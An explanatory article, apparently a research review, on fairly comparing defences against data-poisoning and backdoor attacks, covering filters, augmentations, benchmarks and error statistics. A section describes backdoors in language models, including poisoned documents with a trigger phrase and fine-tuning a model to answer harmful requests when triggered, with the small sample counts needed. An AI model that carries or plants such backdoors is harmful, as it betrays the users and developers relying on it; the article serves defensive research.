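Average and worst-case results can also rank real defences differently. In Pan and colleagues' comparison of filters, the average attack success rate across seven attacks was 19.9% with confusion training and 39.0% with Beatrix. The worst-case rate was 100% with confusion training and 94.9% with Beatrix.

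The last row of the invented table can't be calculated from the other two. Taking the lower figure in each column gives 2% and 5%, and multiplying the figures gives 1.2% and 4%, but both methods assume that the defences do not interfere with each other. A filter may discard clean images that the training method needs. Robust training can also make poisoned samples harder to find. Weng and colleagues saw two classic filters do no better than guessing after adversarial training. An attacker who faces both defences may also choose a third attack, such as a fainter patch that partly escapes the filter and partly survives the training.

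### A filter and an augmentation, separately and together

*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) measured a combination of this kind on 100 classes of ImageNet, with about 127,000 training images. The researchers pasted a 50-by-50-pixel trigger on half or all of the images of one class. They trained a network on these images without labels, then trained a simple classifier on top of it with a small set of clean, labelled images. The attack resembles a consistent-label attack because the attacker has no labels to change and patches only the target class.

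Their filter, PatchSearch, works without labels or trusted data:

1. Train a network on the poisoned images and sort them into 1,000 clusters by their representations.
2. For a given image, find the small square that most strongly ties it to its cluster.
3. Paste that square on 1,000 other images and count how many move to the same cluster. A trigger moves many of them.
4. Score a few images from every cluster, drop the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeat until none are left.
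5. Use the 20 highest-scoring squares to train a classifier that recognises the trigger, and remove every training image that it flags.

The search scores only about 6% of the images. In the three settings where Tejankar and colleagues report detection results, the filter found at least 98% of the poisoned images, and 48% to 60% of the images it removed were poisoned.

The augmentation was i-CutMix, a version of CutMix for learning without labels. The table gives results for a transformer network with 0.5% of the training set poisoned, averaged over ten target classes.

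| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 70.6% | 46.9% |
| i-CutMix | 4.9% | 75.6% | 72.2% |
| PatchSearch | 0.8% | 70.2% | 64.5% |
| Both | 0.4% | 75.2% | 74.2% |
| i-CutMix on unpoisoned data | 0.3% | 75.6% | 74.4% |

The filter has the lower attack success rate, but i-CutMix has the higher accuracy, even on triggered images. Together they come close to a model trained on unpoisoned data. If each defence had cut the success rate by the same factor as it did alone, the combined rate would have been about 0.1%, which is lower than the 0.3% of a model with no backdoor, since even that model gives a few triggered images the target label by mistake.

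Combining PatchSearch with i-CutMix worked partly because the researchers ran PatchSearch on a network trained without i-CutMix, an augmentation that weakens the trigger PatchSearch has to find. For one pairing of network and training method, the attack was too weak for PatchSearch to detect, so they reused the dataset they had already cleaned using a more vulnerable network. A developer who used i-CutMix from the start might get a worse result.

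Tejankar and colleagues also tested parts of i-CutMix separately, for one target class. Pasting a black box or random noise on the training images had little effect on the attack. Pasting pieces of other images gave the most protection, reducing successful attacks from 1,412 to 104 out of 4,950. Adding the mixed loss, which serves the same purpose as CutMix's mixed labels, improved accuracy the most, raising clean accuracy from 71.4% to 75.6%, but it also increased successful attacks from 104 to 268.

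These experiments cover only the patch column of the invented table. PatchSearch assumes the trigger is a patch smaller than the main object in the image, so it would probably miss a faint pattern across the whole image.

### Unequal information

Some comparisons give one defence information that a real defender would not have. Geiping and colleagues helped the filters by telling them exactly how many training images were poisoned, but in the patch experiment they made filtering harder by poisoning half of the target class. The published figures therefore don't show how well the filters would have worked with only a rough estimate of the number of poisoned images and a smaller poisoned share of the class.

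The same paper includes an experiment that suits filters much better. The attacker makes faint changes to 500 training images so that their representations surround the representation of one chosen test image, and the victim retrains only the last layer of the network. Geiping and colleagues call this setting ideal for filters because the representations of so many poisoned images cluster together.

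| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 minutes |
| Deep k-NN | 75% | 91.9% | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.3% | 7 minutes |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% | 9 minutes |
| Training on artificial poisons | 10% | 88.6% | 40 minutes |

Here the two classic filters did at least as well as the researchers' own method, kept more accuracy and took much less time. The same filters had failed against the 4-by-4 patches. A reader who saw only one of these experiments would draw the wrong conclusion about filters in general.

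Other settings exclude filters. Borgnia and colleagues had to leave them out when they patched every image in the target class, so the most severe test in their table compares only augmentations. If the attacker instead adds patched images from other classes with mismatched labels, the target class keeps its own clean images, and a researcher can run filtering and non-filtering defences on the same data.

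Extra clean data can also make a comparison uneven. Pan and colleagues gave 1,000 clean images to every method that could use them, including their own, but activation clustering and Anti-Backdoor Learning could not. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison "might not be fair", partly for this reason and partly because their own method does not need labels for the clean images. Giving each method the same amount of data doesn't guarantee fairness either, since they say confusion training normally needs at least 2,000 labelled clean images.

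One way to handle this is to vary the resource and report the result for each amount. Tejankar and colleagues did this when comparing PatchSearch with an earlier defence that trains a new model on trusted images. With trusted data equal to 25% of the training set, the earlier defence had a clean accuracy of 44.6%, and 38 of 4,950 attacks succeeded. With 5%, its accuracy was 32.1% and 54 attacks succeeded. PatchSearch used no trusted data; its accuracy was 49.4% and 50 attacks succeeded. A developer can use these figures to judge how much trusted data would make the earlier defence worth considering. In this case, even with a quarter of the training set, its attack success rate was only slightly lower than PatchSearch's, and its accuracy was almost five points lower.

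### Why the poisoned percentage misleads

Researchers often try to make attacks comparable by poisoning the same percentage of the data. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this works by poisoning 1% of each training set, with sizes ranging from 500 images to the full 50,000 of CIFAR-10.

The table gives the success rates of two of their attacks. One, convex polytope, makes faint changes to training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen test image, and uses no patch. The other is the attack from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*.

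| Training images | Poisoned images | Convex polytope | Label-consistent patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 100% | 6% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 88% | 10% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 76% | 4% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 55% | 30% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 43% | 68% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 26% | 92% |

When 1% of the training data is poisoned, convex polytope is by far the stronger attack on a small dataset, and the patch is by far the stronger on a large one. Each attack kept its original training setup in this experiment, so the gap between the columns partly reflects differences in setup. When Schwarzschild and colleagues tested all the attacks in the same setup, success rates still changed with dataset size, but without a clear trend.

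For a comparison between filters and other defences, the percentage hides a further problem. The strength of a patch attack depends largely on the number of poisoned samples, while spectral signatures and similar filters depend on the poisoned share of the images under one label. The same 1% can therefore mean quite different tests:

| Training set | Mislabelled patched images | Share of the whole set | Share of the target label |
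|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1% | 9% |
| One tenth of CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 1% | 50% |

If 1% of the training images are poisoned, using a tenth of CIFAR-10 instead of the full dataset gives the attacker a tenth as many poisoned images, but they make up the same share of their label, so the filter has the same proportion to work with. With CIFAR-100, the attacker has as many poisoned images as with the full CIFAR-10, but they make up half of their label, and spectral scores stop working at that share. A researcher who reports only "1% poisoned" could therefore favour either the filtering or the non-filtering defence by choosing the dataset.

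The budget should also be realistic. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class. An attacker who controls one website may therefore struggle to poison a large part of a class, but one who supplies a whole dataset has no such limit.

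### A near-constant number in language models

The strongest evidence for counting poisoned samples comes from experiments on text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models normally train on more text, so they gave each model about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The largest model therefore trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

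Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 of these documents to the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each setting, 72 in total.

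The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If a test let the attacker poison a fixed 0.0035% of the training data, the attacker could use more than 5,000 documents against the largest model, over twenty times as many as the attack needs.

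Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result.

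In another experiment, the backdoor made a model switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but the attack needed more of them when many were in the same batch. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, so 250 examples in a few batches may have less effect than 250 spread over many.

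Attack strength does not always depend only on the number of poisoned samples. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiment, the convex polytope attack became weaker as that number rose from 5 to 500. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, and they did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive later safety training.

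They did not test a filter either. If a filter wrongly flagged one clean token in a thousand, it would flag 260 million clean tokens in the largest model's training data, along with at most 420,000 poisoned ones. Automatic deletion could still be practical, because losing 0.1% of the text would hardly hurt the model, but there would be too much flagged text to check by hand.

### How much the results vary by chance

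Many poisoning experiments use few trials because each one requires training a new model. If an attack targets a single test image, a trial has only two outcomes. With *N* trials and an observed success rate *p*, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points for 20 trials and 5 points for 100. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose 100 trials as a compromise between precision and the amount of computation required. They report that earlier papers used 10, 30 or 50.

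Twenty trials can still be enough to detect a large difference. Borgnia and colleagues tested several augmentations against Witches' Brew, the attack on a single image. When the attacker did not know the defence, the success rate was about 5% both for mixing four images at a time and for MaxUp, which trains on the most difficult of several altered copies. When the attacker adapted to each defence, the rate was 55% for mixing and 20% for MaxUp. This 35-point gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. The drop from 75% to 60% with CutMix against an adaptive attacker is only about one standard error and could easily be chance.

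When every trial has the same outcome, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which understates the uncertainty. An attack with a true success rate of 14% would still fail 20 times out of 20 one time in twenty. With 100 trials, the same is true of an attack with a 3% success rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore set *p* to one half in the formula whenever there are fewer than five successes or five failures.

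A patch backdoor seems to avoid the problem, because researchers can paste the trigger on many test images in each trial. But all the images in a trial share one model, one trigger and one pair of classes, and a backdoor that the model has learned badly will fail on most of them together. If the underlying success rate varies between trials with a standard deviation of *s*, and each of *N* trials uses *m* images, the standard error is approximately

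$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(s^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{m}\right)}$$

Geiping and colleagues used 20 trials with 1,000 triggered images each. If all 20,000 images were independent, a success rate of 70% would have a standard error of 0.3 points. The reported error for the noise patch without a defence is 4.5 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 20 points between trials. Running four times as many trials would halve this error, but testing ten times as many images per trial would hardly reduce it.

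In their patch results, the noise trigger's success rate was four points lower with CutMix than with training on noise patches, but the standard error of that difference is about eight points, too large to show that CutMix was better. For the logo trigger, the success rate was 40 points lower with CutMix, a difference of over six times the standard error. Activation clustering seemed to raise the noise trigger's success rate by ten points, but that difference is also too close to its standard error to show that the filter did harm.

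Researchers can reduce the noise by testing every defence on the same poisoned datasets, triggers and class pairs, so that an unusually easy trial affects all of them. The worst-case figure tends to be too high because it is the highest of several uncertain figures. Rerunning the worst-case attack with new random seeds corrects for this.

### What benchmarks standardise

Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark for attacks based on their criticisms. It fixes the datasets, networks and number of poisoned images, draws the classes at random but reproducibly, and runs 100 trials for most tests. Backdoor attacks can use any 5-by-5 patch at test time, but the changes to the training images must be faint.

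Under these rules, two backdoor attacks succeeded in only 1.0% and 2.7% of trials when the victim trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10. In setups close to their original papers, they had succeeded 86% and 69% of the time. A defence that did nothing would look nearly perfect if it were tested only against these two attacks. The rule on faint changes also excludes the mislabelled visible patch, so this benchmark cannot provide the patch results that a test of non-filtering defences needs.

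The 2022 version of BackdoorBench, by Wu and colleagues, tests eight attacks against nine defences and against no defence. It uses five poison budgets from 0.1% to 10%, five networks and four datasets, which makes 8,000 combinations. The standard BadNets trigger is a white 3-by-3 square in the bottom right corner, enlarged for Tiny ImageNet. The networks train without augmentation, so the results do not show what happens when crops and flips disturb the square.

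The benchmark measures clean accuracy, attack success rate and robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their correct class. Robust accuracy matters because a defence can stop the model from classifying a patched cat as a truck but leave it classifying the cat as a dog. Most defences that lowered the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 also restored the correct class, but they often did not on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have many more classes.

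Testing several poisoning budgets was important because more poison does not always make a stronger attack. When a label-consistent attack poisoned 5% of the data, all 500 images that Anti-Backdoor Learning set aside as suspicious were clean, and the defence failed. At 10%, all 500 were poisoned. Fine-tuning on clean images also removed some backdoors more easily at 10% than at 5%.

The choice of network can also mislead. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the BadNets patch failed to install a backdoor in EfficientNet-B3, one of the five networks, even without a defence.

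In *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, Wu, Chen and colleagues say they kept each defence's settings fixed across all experiments. They took the settings from the original papers where possible, and otherwise looked for values that reproduced the published results. They argue that tuning every defence for every attack would be a poor guide to practice, since a user has no rule for finding the best settings. Using fixed settings is fairer than tuning only one's own method, but it may favour defences whose original papers used attacks similar to the benchmark's.

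All 8,000 results use a single random seed. When Wu and colleagues repeated part of the work with five seeds, most results changed little, but two defences varied a lot. Anti-Backdoor Learning was unstable at low budgets because it did not reliably find the poisoned samples. Neural Cleanse repairs a model only if it detects a backdoor, so the attack success rate was low in some runs and high in others, and the average is not representative of either group.

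BackdoorBench gives filtering and non-filtering defences different resources, so its results do not settle which group is better. Its five non-filtering defences all repair a trained model, and each gets clean images equal to 5% of the training data, or 2,500 on CIFAR-10. The other four defences look for poisoned samples in the training set and get no clean images. The benchmark also has no non-filtering defences that work during training, such as CutMix, adversarial training or differentially private training.

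### A protocol for comparing defences

A fair comparison could follow these steps:

1. **State what each defence can see.** List its access to training images, labels, trusted clean data, the number of poisoned samples and the size of the trigger. If one defence needs something the others lack, run it with several amounts.
2. **State what the attacker can change.** Say whether this includes labels, and give the number of poisoned samples, their share of the whole dataset and their share of the target label. Use at least one low and one high budget.
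3. **Test a mislabelled patch and a stealthy attack.** Check first that both work on the undefended model with the same network and augmentation. Try more than one patch pattern and position.
4. **Add an adaptive attack for each defence.** Fix the defence's settings beforehand, and let the attacker know them.
5. **Run the filter and the non-filtering defence separately and together.** Use the same poisoned datasets for all three, and design a separate adaptive attack for the combination.
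6. **Report the worst case for each defence, with its error across trials.** Give clean accuracy, robust accuracy, the share of clean data discarded and the total computing time alongside it.
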